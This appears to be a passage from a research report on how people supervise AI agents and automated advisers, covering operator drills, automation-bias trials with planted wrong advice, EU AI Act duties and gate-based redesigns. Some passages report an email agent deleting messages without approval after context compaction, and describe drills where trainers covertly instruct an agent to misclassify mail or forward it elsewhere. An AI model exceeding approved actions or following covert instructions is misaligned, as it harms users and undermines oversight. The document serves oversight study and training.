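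Unpredictable practice probably works best when the operator already knows the system's normal modes and the surprises share a common principle. For a person who supervises an AI agent, that principle could be that a rule holds only where something enforces it. For example, an instruction typed into the conversation can disappear, while a block in the email account's settings stays until somebody changes it. Practice in which instructions are lost in several different ways could teach this, though nobody seems to have tried it.

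### How long it lasts

The pilots and students in these experiments took their tests within hours or days of training. People who supervise AI agents may wait months for a change that matters, and by then they may have forgotten much of their training.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) found in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* that pilots who mostly let the automation fly could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. The thinking skills needed to fly by hand, such as working out what to do next, had held up less well. How well pilots kept these thinking skills seemed to depend on how actively they followed what the automation was doing.

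The skills an operator needs when an AI agent fails are mostly mental rather than manual. She has to remember what the agent may do, notice when it has done something else and decide how to stop it. If these skills fade without active practice, passively supervising the agent will not maintain them, however many hours she spends on it.

This research does not establish how often operators need refresher training. Regulators have used earlier research on forgotten flying skills to set minimum requirements for recent practice, but nothing comparable exists for failure exposure. In the experiment with 45 people, the differences in trust between the groups disappeared during the test a week after training. That fits Manzey and colleagues' finding that trust recovers, and it weakly suggests that an operator's confidence is a poor indicator of when she needs a refresher.

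A simple approach is to test operators at intervals and lengthen or shorten the intervals according to the results. A ten-minute test each month takes two hours a year. A test should also follow any update that affects what the system may do without approval.

### What too many failures teach

Practising with failures can also make people distrust a system that is nearly always right. In the hotel-review exercises by He and colleagues, half of the AI's answers were wrong, and the practice did not make people better at using an adviser that was right 80% of the time. Slides from the National Academies describe this risk as the "cry wolf" effect, in which people who trust automation too little ignore it or turn it off.

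How much checking is worthwhile depends on how likely a failure is. Let *p* be the chance that a rule has lapsed since the last check, *L* the cost of not noticing and *c* the cost of checking. A check pays for itself when

*p × L > c*

Suppose looking in the Trash folder takes one minute, and restoring emails after an unnoticed lapse takes two hours. A check is then worthwhile if the chance of a lapse is greater than 1 in 120. In an ordinary stretch of work the chance may be 1 in 1,000, and a user who checks the folder after every few emails wastes her time. Right after compaction it may be far higher. The agent that Wang and colleagues tested went on to delete emails in 30 of 100 sessions. At that rate, a one-minute check would save about 36 minutes on average.

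Users who finish training believing that the agent breaks its rules half the time will check it constantly or stop using it. If they learn instead that it usually follows its rules but may lose them after a session summary, they can focus their checks on the work that follows a summary.

The Berlin experiments suggest that a few failures in training are enough to help. The students who benefited had experienced either two missed alarms among ten faults or a single wrong diagnosis.

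### A drill with a rule that changes

The drill below, which nobody has tested, applies these findings to an AI agent that sorts email. The drill needs a trainer, an operator who already knows how to use and stop the agent, and a practice account filled with invented emails so that mistakes can't do harm.

The operator tells the agent to suggest what to delete and to ask before deleting. The trainer works at another computer and has access to the agent's settings and session summary. The operator knows that some runs will include a change, but not which runs, when it will happen, or what will change. She also knows that changes are much rarer in real use.

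The first session has ten runs of 100 emails each, and the trainer interferes in four of the runs. In one of these four, the operator sees a notice but the rules stay the same. A second session a month later has three runs and one rule change, of a kind she has never practised.

| Run | What the trainer does | When | Where the operator could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Removes "ask before deleting" from the session summary | After email 70 | Emails in the Trash that she did not approve |
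| 5 | Starts a session summary that keeps the rule | After email 40 | A notice appears, but nothing has changed |
| 6 | Secretly tells the agent to treat unpaid invoices as clutter | After email 20 | The list that the agent asks her to approve |
| 9 | Switches the agent to a mode that sends replies without asking | After email 55 | The mode label and the Sent folder |
| Second session, run 2 | Lets the agent forward mail to another address | After email 35 | The account's forwarding settings |

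Run 3, in which the agent fails to ask, corresponds to the missed alarm in Berlin, and run 6, in which it asks but proposes something bad, corresponds to the wrong diagnosis. The trainer should try each change beforehand, because an agent that has lost its instruction may still wait for approval. If it does, he can tell it directly to delete.

The trainer should vary the order, timing and size of the change for each operator, because colleagues will tell each other about the exercise. Some changes should affect a single email and others dozens. In some runs the operator should also have another task, such as answering a colleague's questions, because complacency appears mainly when people have to divide their attention.

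For each run, the trainer records:

- how many unapproved actions the agent took before the operator noticed
- which folders and labels she had looked at by then, and what she says they showed
- what she thinks has changed, in her own words, before anyone explains it
- how she tried to stop the agent, and how long it took until it really stopped
- any change that she reported when there was none

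A rating of how much the operator trusts the agent can't replace these measures. According to the National Academies slides, trust and dependence on automation are often only weakly related, and the Berlin students' trust recovered while their checking stayed high.

Suppose in run 3 the agent first deletes an email without approval at email 74. The operator opens the Trash folder at email 90 and finds eleven emails she never approved for deletion. She types "stop", which has no effect, and closes the program 40 seconds later. When asked what happened, she says the agent "went wrong". She has noticed the change late and has not understood it. The trainer shows her the session summary and lets her find the missing rule. They then repeat the run with the same change at a different point, as van Leeuwen's pilots did after each explanation.

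An organisation with forty operators could also test whether the drill works. Twenty do the first session, and the other twenty only read a briefing. A month later, all forty do the second session, which gives each group 20 runs with a change and 40 without. The results below are invented.

| | Changes reported | False reports | *d'* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing only | 9 of 20 | 2 of 40 | 1.5 |
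| Drill | 15 of 20 | 14 of 40 | 1.1 |

The drilled operators catch more changes, but they also raise far more false reports. Their *d'*, which measures how well they tell runs with a change from runs without one, is lower. The drill would have made them more suspicious but no better at telling the runs apart, and the trainer should use fewer changes or spend longer teaching operators where to look. If they had caught the same 15 changes with only two false reports, *d'* would be 2.3, and the drill would have taught them something the briefing did not.

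## Does general training in AI protect against wrong advice?

A drill like this one prepares an operator for a single product, and somebody has to rewrite it when the product changes. Many employers instead offer general courses in AI literacy, which explain what AI models can do, how to phrase requests and how to judge the answers. These courses suit systems whose rules keep changing, because most of what they teach doesn't depend on a particular version. But they help only if people who have taken one can reject wrong advice from a system that is usually right.

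### Twenty hours of training and three wrong answers

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's team in Lahore tested whether general AI training protects against wrong advice in a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All of them had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

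Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their usual reference sources and, if they wished, read recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o, a 2024 model). Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or contradicted each one, their final diagnosis and sensible next steps.

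| | Sound advice on all six cases | Errors in three of the six | Adjusted difference, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The 14-point gap is an average over six cases, and both groups received the same advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the group offered wrong advice scored about 28 points lower, on average, on the other three. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The rest could not be misled by it, so the loss was probably larger among those who consulted it.

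The course had covered critical evaluation, the skill the physicians needed here, and they did not have to read the recommendations. The result suggests that such a course is not enough by itself.

### What a trial of trained people leaves open

Both groups had taken the course, so the 14 points measure the automation bias that remained after training, not the effect of the course. Untrained physicians might have lost 28 points to the same errors, which would mean the course halved the loss, or 14, which would mean it had no effect. They might even have lost less, if the course made people more willing to consult ChatGPT.

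Separating these possibilities requires four groups, with trained and untrained people each split between sound and flawed advice. The effect of training is then the loss from flawed advice among untrained people minus the same loss among trained people. Such a trial would have to be large. The interval around the 14-point loss extends about 5.7 points each way, and subtracting one such loss from another widens it by a factor of √2, to about 8 points each way. With 88 physicians, the course would have to remove more than half of the loss for its effect to be distinguishable from chance.

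The trial also had no group that worked without AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an earlier trial in Pakistan that had one. All 60 of its physicians had also had AI training. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4 per cent, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6 per cent, in about the same time per case. If the two trials used comparable cases, even the physicians who received flawed advice did better than they would have done without AI. This loose comparison suggests that habitually refusing AI advice would have been a poor defence.

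In the earlier trial's abstract, the researchers conclude that AI education is critically needed, but they varied access to the model, not education, so their result doesn't support that. The model alone also scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so trained people evidently also didn't use some good advice.

### A tutorial about people's own mistakes

Some experiments compare people who had a lesson with people who had none, though the lessons are much shorter than 20 hours. In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions about short passages, with advice from an AI. Between two batches of questions, some took a tutorial that gave them the correct answers and explained why those were right and why their own wrong choices were wrong.

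The idea was that people who overestimate their own ability ignore advice they ought to take. The chess players described earlier accepted or rejected suggestions according to their confidence in themselves, so correcting that confidence should have led to better choices.

The tutorial helped people who had at first misjudged their own performance to judge it more accurately. Liu, who also reanalysed these data, found that their average error fell by about a third, from 1.67 to 1.14.

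The tutorial hardly improved their answers. On questions the AI got wrong, Liu compared how accuracy changed between batches for people who took the tutorial and people who didn't. The tutorial group's accuracy changed by −1.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −8.9 to 6.0. A gain of a few points is still possible, but a gain of more than six is unlikely.

The original study found that the tutorial had mixed effects on reliance in general. People who had overestimated themselves relied on the AI more appropriately afterward, while people who had underestimated themselves did worse. The researchers suggest that the second group began to think they were better than the AI after learning how well they had done.

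Accurate self-knowledge might not help with wrong advice, because someone who learns that she gets four questions in six right still doesn't know which two she gets wrong. When the AI disagrees with her, she has a better idea of the odds but is no better at telling who is right on that question.

### Learning the task with an AI

Another approach is to make people better at the task itself, so they can recognise a wrong answer. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tried this with medical trainees at a teaching hospital in China, who learned to tell cancerous from benign nodules on lung scans.

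The 336 trainees in the first experiment heard a one-hour lecture and then attended a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. For half of them, the workshop included an AI that outlined each nodule, described its features and estimated the probability of cancer. All of them then diagnosed 30 new scans, again with or without the AI, which was right on 25. Everyone who used it heard that it could be wrong and that the diagnosis was their own responsibility.

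| AI in the workshop | AI while diagnosing | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.8% | | |
| Yes | No | 71.0% | | |
| No | Yes | 75.5% | 77.2% | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 81.3% | 84.5% | 65.5% |

Trainees who had seen the AI in the workshop used it better afterwards, but only on the 25 scans where it was right. On the five where it was wrong, they did no better than trainees who had never worked with it before.

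The paper reports a more encouraging figure from a second analysis, which counts the AI as calling a nodule cancerous only if it gave a probability of at least 95 per cent. In this analysis, trainees who had the AI in the workshop overrode its mistakes in 81 per cent of cases, compared with 71 per cent for the other trainees. But the analysis also counts the AI as wrong if it rated a cancerous nodule 80 per cent likely to be cancer. A trainee who agreed with that rating and called the nodule cancerous is recorded as overriding the AI, so the first measure is the better guide to whether people catch wrong advice.

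### When the AI help stops partway

The second experiment changed the conditions during the task, which few studies do. Its 240 trainees fell into three groups: one never had the AI, one had it for the first 15 scans and then lost it, and one saw a simplified version without a list of features in the workshop, then diagnosed every scan alone.

All three groups diagnosed the last 15 scans unaided. Trainees who had earlier used the AI were right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 77.8 per cent for those who never had it and 82.4 per cent for those who had seen the simplified version. The first of these groups had rejected 76 per cent of the AI's wrong calls but only 14 per cent of its right ones.

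This is consistent with the process-control experiment in which operators did worse after their decision aid disappeared, because the comparisons differ. Those operators did worse than they had with a working aid, whereas the trainees did better than people who had never had one. A person who loses an aid can do worse than before and still do better than if she had learned alone.

He, Li and colleagues think the trainees learned because they could compare the AI's estimate with the scan, which stayed on the screen beside it, and because the best performers won money. They do not expect the same learning with AI that produces finished text or code. Users of an email agent are in a similar position if they see only its list of suggested deletions and never open the emails.

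The change was also the easiest kind to notice, because the AI disappeared. The experiment provides direct evidence about losing an aid during use, but none about an aid that stays on the screen and gets worse.

Training everyone with the same AI had a cost when the researchers combined people's judgements. If three people are each right with probability *p* and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right with probability

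*P = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)*

Trainees who had the AI only in the workshop were right 71 per cent of the time, so a majority vote of three should be right about 80 per cent of the time if their mistakes were independent. Committees simulated from the trainees' answers were right 73 per cent of the time, because people tended to misjudge the same scans. The shortfall was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for people who never had the AI. The difference is small, but an organisation that relies on a second person to catch mistakes should not assume that two people from the same course will make different ones.

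### General courses and specific warnings

Teaching people about a particular weakness has worked better than general training. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju cite an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a brief session explained that a model can perform differently on different kinds of data. People who attended relied less on the model for cases unlike its training data. This fits the earlier finding that people who know when a system tends to fail catch more of its failures. Such a lesson is also closer to what operators need when their system has changed, because they too must recognise that its old record no longer applies.

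Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial since mid-2025 that compares how people with and without a general AI course respond to wrong advice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limitations, then did a diagnostic exercise using a chatbot. Its title suggests a comparison between working with and without the AI, which would not isolate the effect of the lecture. Qazi's team has turned to on-screen cues in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026).

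### What European law requires

Training is nevertheless a legal duty for many organisations in the European Union. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, which use them in their work. Its strictest rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. Three of its articles concern the people who supervise AI.

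| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Take measures to support AI literacy among staff | In its present form since 27 July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as some in employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
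| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Give oversight to people who are competent and trained and have the authority to act | The same dates as Article 14 |

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The same law weakened Article 4. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* (2026), organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the amended text, they must only take measures to support it and need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

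The legislators said they changed the old duty because it was a burden, particularly for smaller companies, and did not suit every kind of organisation. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) advises companies to document their training, but says they do not have to certify that individuals are competent.

The amendments did not rewrite Articles 14 and 26, but they let the European Commission limit Article 14 for some AI in regulated products where the safety law for those products already gives equivalent protection.

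Most people who supervise AI agents at work will probably deal only with Article 4. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) class an agent that screens CVs as high-risk, but not an ordinary coding agent. In April 2026, before the amendments passed, they noted that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents and that the technical standard on human oversight was still a working draft. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. If they are right, the law already rules out some silent changes in high-risk systems, whatever training the operators have had.

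### How the law compares with the trials

The physicians in Lahore had 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. An employer that provided this much training would very likely satisfy Article 4, yet its staff could still score 14 points lower when given wrong advice. The new wording is realistic, because no published course guarantees that people will resist such advice, but it also gives employers less reason to find out whether their own course works.

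Under Article 14, oversight depends partly on awareness of over-reliance. The evidence that awareness protects people is weak. In the Berlin experiments, most students who had only been warned about their diagnostic aid were unprepared when it first failed. The trainees in the lung-scan study knew that the AI made mistakes, yet when it was wrong, about a third of their diagnoses were wrong too.

Article 26 requires competence as well as training, which leaves room for criteria more useful than a course certificate. Knowledge of the task may matter more than knowledge of AI. Wrong advice reduced performance less among Liu's dermatologists, who were working in their own field, than among the art judges, but this is only suggestive because the tasks differed.

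An employer could measure competence directly by giving staff past cases with known answers, along with the AI's advice. Suppose the AI is wrong on ten of 50 cases, and staff must catch at least eight of those errors to pass. Someone who normally catches nine errors in ten would pass about 93 per cent of the time, and someone who normally catches half would pass about 5 per cent of the time. The employer should also score the 40 cases on which the AI is right, since a person who rejects all the AI's advice would catch all ten errors.

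None of the three articles says how often to repeat training. A pass on this test applies to the version of the system that produced the advice, so staff should retake it with new cases after an update that may have changed where the system goes wrong.

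## When does redesigning the system work better than training the operator?

Retesting staff after each update makes the employer pay for someone else's change, and it may be the wrong remedy. If a system keeps surprising experienced operators, its makers could redesign it, and operators might then have much less to learn.

### A fault that researchers have known about for decades

The cockpit is the clearest example. *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* (Mumaw, 2021) reports that researchers have studied the autopilot's controls and displays for more than thirty years and know their faults well. A few redesigns removed or reduced pilots' confusion and errors, but the newest airliners have changed little, and mode confusion still contributes to accidents.

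Mumaw gives an economic explanation for why manufacturers keep old designs. A new design is riskier to certify, and if it differs too much from the old one, pilots need more training and can no longer fly both aircraft under the same qualification. Boeing kept its 737 MAX course short for similar reasons. The cost of training therefore discourages redesigns that would reduce the need for it.

Training courses do not fully cover existing designs either. *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (Aviation Today, 2005) reports that the MD-11's training material documented fewer than half of the 289 rules that govern changes between its vertical modes.

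Mumaw's "Plan B" is an extra display that airlines could add to existing cockpits, showing what the automation is doing now and what it will do next. Wickens reproduces an example in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*. An aircraft is climbing, and the pilot has dialled in 25,000 feet, but the flight computer requires it to cross a point on its route at 3,500 feet. The display shows both altitudes and puts a green box around 3,500, the one in force. The pilot can see that the aircraft will go to 25,000 feet afterwards.

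### Training and a new display for the same autopilot

Feary and colleagues also tested a new display in their MD-11 experiment, in which a two-hour tutor did little for pilots who already knew the aircraft. The new display named what the aircraft was trying to do, whereas the old one named the method the autopilot was using to control speed and altitude.

Suppose air traffic control keeps an MD-11 high, past the point where it should have started down. The flight computer flies the descent at close to the maximum speed to get back to the planned path, and the crew should know that they may miss an altitude restriction. If the planned path is instead too steep, the computer holds a lower speed until the path flattens out. The old display showed "PITCH" and "IDLE" in both cases, so only the target speed distinguished them. The new display showed "LATE DESCENT" in the first case and "DESCENT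 OVERSPEED" in the second.

| | Old display, no tutor | Old display, tutor | New display, tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could say what the aircraft was doing now | 60% | 70% | 83% |
| Could set up the mode display for the next event | 79% | 86% | 91% |
| Could say which altitude to expect next | 64% | 79% | 96% |
| Average hours on the MD-11 | 1,672 | 1,022 | 604 |

Although the pilots with both the tutor and the new display had the least experience with the aircraft, they did significantly better on all three questions than those with neither. Feary and colleagues conclude that pilots need both, but no group had the new display without the tutor, so the study can't show that the tutor was necessary.

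The size of the display's benefit is also uncertain. The study had only 27 pilots, split into three groups, and the test suited the new display. Pilots using that display had to choose one label for the next event, while the others had to choose two. The written questions also used the new display's names for the aircraft's behaviour.

Some of the new labels still need explaining, since few pilots would guess what "DESCENT OVERSPEED" means. But an unfamiliar label at least gives a pilot a reason to ask, whereas "PITCH" and "IDLE" looked the same as they had on many other flights.

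### A warning beside the recommendation

In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, flawed recommendations lowered the scores of physicians with AI training by 14 points. Their second trial tested whether an on-screen cue could help people reject wrong advice. In it, 72 physicians, all with at least ten hours' training in using language models, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

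Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. The researchers averaged ratings from three AI models from different families. Physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Both groups had taken a course, so the result shows that a cue can add something that training left out. It does not show which of the two cues, the test score or the light, helped. The test score is a fixed number, like the reliability figure in a briefing, so an update to ChatGPT could make it wrong. The light depends on a fresh check of each recommendation, so it should turn red more often if ChatGPT gets worse, though the trial did not test this.

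The light depends on the models behind it, which may easily spot an error that researchers planted but miss one that the models would have made themselves. Suppose an adviser is wrong in ten cases out of 100 and a physician catches five of those errors unaided. She then gets a light and stops checking the cases marked green. If the light flags eight of the ten errors, she misses two instead of five. If the models share most of the adviser's mistakes and the light flags only three, she misses seven, two more than she would have without it.

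### Systems that show their reasoning

A system can also show the operator how it reached its advice, which researchers call transparency. Wickens counts 15 studies of transparency, of which 12 found that it reduced the harm done when automation failed, and none found that it increased the harm. He includes explanations given in training before people use the system, so his count does not compare design with training.

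Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, describes one of the experiments behind his view, in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that advised them on how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of perfect advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would send one aircraft into the path of another. The standard radar screen shows traffic from above, which makes heights hard to judge. Half the participants also had a side view, and the aid's first failure harmed their performance much less.

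The side view let them check the advice against the traffic. Other kinds of explanation have done less well. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, by Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), students steered a simulated ship away from collisions using an aid that was right on 28 of 32 turns. Those who knew in advance which factors the aid considered followed it more often, and steered more safely, than people in an earlier experiment. The aid had also changed since then, so the briefing may not account for all of the improvement. In a second experiment, displaying the aid's confidence in each recommendation brought no benefit.

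*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also reports no benefit from showing an aid's confidence. The traffic-light rating shown to physicians did help, perhaps because it came from other models rather than from the adviser.

A good explanation doesn't help an operator who doesn't read it. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 120 missions. An aid recommended one of the vehicles, and it was 65 per cent reliable for some participants and 90 per cent for others.

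All participants saw the aid's scores for each vehicle. Some also saw how it had calculated them, including which hazards, such as thunderstorms, it had taken into account. If it had left out a storm on the map, the storm's symbol was missing from the aid's chart.

The fuller display helped people accept the less reliable aid's good advice, but it did not help them reject the more reliable aid's wrong recommendations. They rejected 65 per cent of these with the fuller display and 67 per cent with the simpler one. With the fuller display, they rejected 76 per cent of the less reliable aid's wrong recommendations. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people stopped examining the explanations once the aid seemed trustworthy, though they did not track eye movements. Neither aid changed during the task, but an operator whose system has just got worse after a good run is in a similar position.

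Explanations may even encourage complacency. In *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* (2024), 90 people solved traffic-route problems with an AI's help, and those who received explanations behaved more complacently.

The overall evidence is also less one-sided than Wickens's count suggests. Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Pharmer and colleagues cite another meta-analysis that found a large gain in accuracy and greater reliance on transparent systems. Greater reliance is good while a system works well, but it leaves people more exposed if the system gets worse.

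Displays that show operators what the automation is doing may help less when the automation is an AI agent. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. In two experiments, displays that showed what individual controllers and protective devices were doing helped the crews. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures by itself, as an AI agent does, and displays of its activity did not bring the same benefit.

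### Rules that the software enforces

If watching an agent's work does not reliably help, its makers can limit what it can do. A software gate is a program that sits between the agent and a tool such as an email account. When the agent asks to delete an email, the gate checks the request against a rule, then allows it, refuses it or holds it until the user approves. The rule is stored outside the conversation, so context compaction cannot remove it.

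In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, the agent could use the deletion tool without any check. A gate that blocked unapproved requests to that tool would have prevented all the deletions, including those made after the instruction was restated.

If the gate asks the user to approve every request, the rule again depends on her attention, and she may approve them without reading, as some users of AI agents already do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users now carry almost the whole burden of oversight. They urge developers to slow users down at strategic points, but do not test this recommendation.

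A better gate would require fewer approvals and tie each one to particular items. Suppose an agent is about to delete 200 emails. At five seconds each, separate approvals would take the user about 17 minutes, and she would probably stop reading long before the end. Instead, she could approve one list, and the gate would delete only the emails on it.

A gate covers only the actions its designers thought of. An agent that cannot delete an email may still be able to archive it, forward it or create a filter that deletes future messages. Designers can instead allow only named actions, such as reading and labelling, and refuse everything else. This is much safer, but the agent will be less useful, and a user tired of refusals may switch the gate off.

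An approval gate is another rule that people must know about, like the speed protection that changed the A310's mode near Orly. A user who doesn't know why her agent has stopped may approve whatever lets it continue.

### Updates that keep old lessons true

Gates do not help with advice that has become wrong in new places. A developer can reduce that problem by making the new version right wherever the old one was. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* gives a way to measure this, the compatibility score:

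*C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)*

A score of 1 means that the update has introduced no new mistakes.

The researchers tested the idea with an online game in which players sorted objects with an AI's help. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could always work out the answer themselves, which neither earned nor lost them money. The AI's mistakes followed a pattern that players could learn, such as always being wrong about blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 per cent.

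Suppose a player has learned exactly which 80 objects in every 100 the AI gets right. She accepts those answers and earns $3.20. After the update the AI gets 85 right, but only 72 of them are among the 80 she trusts, so the compatibility score is 0.9. If she goes on as before, she gains $2.88 from the 72 and loses $1.28 on the other eight. That leaves $1.60, half of what she earned before, even though the AI is now more accurate. If she learned the new pattern perfectly, she would earn $3.40.

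The players' results fit this reasoning. Those who got an incompatible update did worse than they would have with no update, because they had to relearn the pattern. Those whose update introduced no new mistakes did better. The task was artificial, but the experiment is fairly direct evidence about updates because, unlike most of the transparency experiments, it changed the system during use.

Ordinary training methods do not produce compatible updates by themselves. The researchers trained simple models to predict deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. One of the updated models was more accurate overall but got right only 40 per cent of the cases its predecessor had got right. To correct this, they changed the quantity that training tries to reduce:

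*new loss = L + λ × D*

*L* is the usual penalty for mistakes, *D* is an extra penalty for mistakes on cases the old version got right, and *λ* sets how much the extra penalty counts. A moderate *λ* made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but increasing compatibility further reduced accuracy more.

This work dates from 2019, and its models were far simpler than today's AI assistants, whose answers often can't be marked right or wrong. The score is still useful to a company that buys AI products. The company can run a few hundred past cases through the old and new versions and list the ones that only the new version gets wrong. Those cases show which of its staff's habits have become unsafe.

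### Telling people what has changed

When an update cannot be compatible, the vendor can at least announce it. An announcement such as "We've improved how your assistant handles email" would leave users guessing, like the volunteers at Civil War Photo Sleuth when they knew only that a model was new. A more useful notice would be "The assistant now moves newsletters to the Trash without asking. It used to ask. To go back, choose 'Ask first' in Settings." Users would learn from it which habit no longer works and how to restore the old behavior.

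Users will miss many notices, however well the vendor words them. If they overlook notices as often as pilots overlook highlighted mode changes, someone who receives one every month would miss about four a year. The software could instead hold the first action that a new rule affects until the user responds to a prompt. Users can't overlook the prompt, but they can dismiss it without reading it, and probably will if one appears every week. Vendors should save such prompts for changes in what the system may do without approval.

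### Matching the remedy to the change

Redesigning the system works better than training the operator when someone can say in advance which action to prevent or which fact the operator lacks. Training has to cover the other cases. The recommendations below are inferred from experiments that mostly tested one remedy at a time.

| Change | Remedy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent loses an instruction that forbids a known action | Design: a gate | The rule should not depend on the agent's memory or the user's attention |
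| One key or answer changes the mode as a side effect | Design: separate controls | The user is thinking about something else when she presses it |
| An update moves an adviser's mistakes to new cases | Design: a compatible update, or a notice that names the cases | Users can't reliably tell that a model has changed |
| Reliability declines slowly | Both: a running count of mistakes, and practice in acting on it | People detect small declines late, and somebody must decide what to do |
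| The system changes mode by its own rules, as in altitude capture | Both: a display of what happens next, and training in the response | Operators may not look, or may not know what the label requires of them |
| Something happens that no designer foresaw | Training, especially practice with varied failures | There is no gate or label for it |

Cost is less of a barrier to redesigning AI products than aircraft, because a vendor can send a new gate or notice to every user overnight, without recertifying a cockpit. The main obstacle is probably that these changes slow people down, which makes a product less attractive.

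An employer can rarely redesign a vendor's product, but it can often decide what the product can access. If an email agent can read messages but not delete them, operators don't need to practise handling unapproved deletions. Their training can then concentrate on mistakes the agent can still make, such as summarising a message wrongly, and on who is allowed to widen its access.
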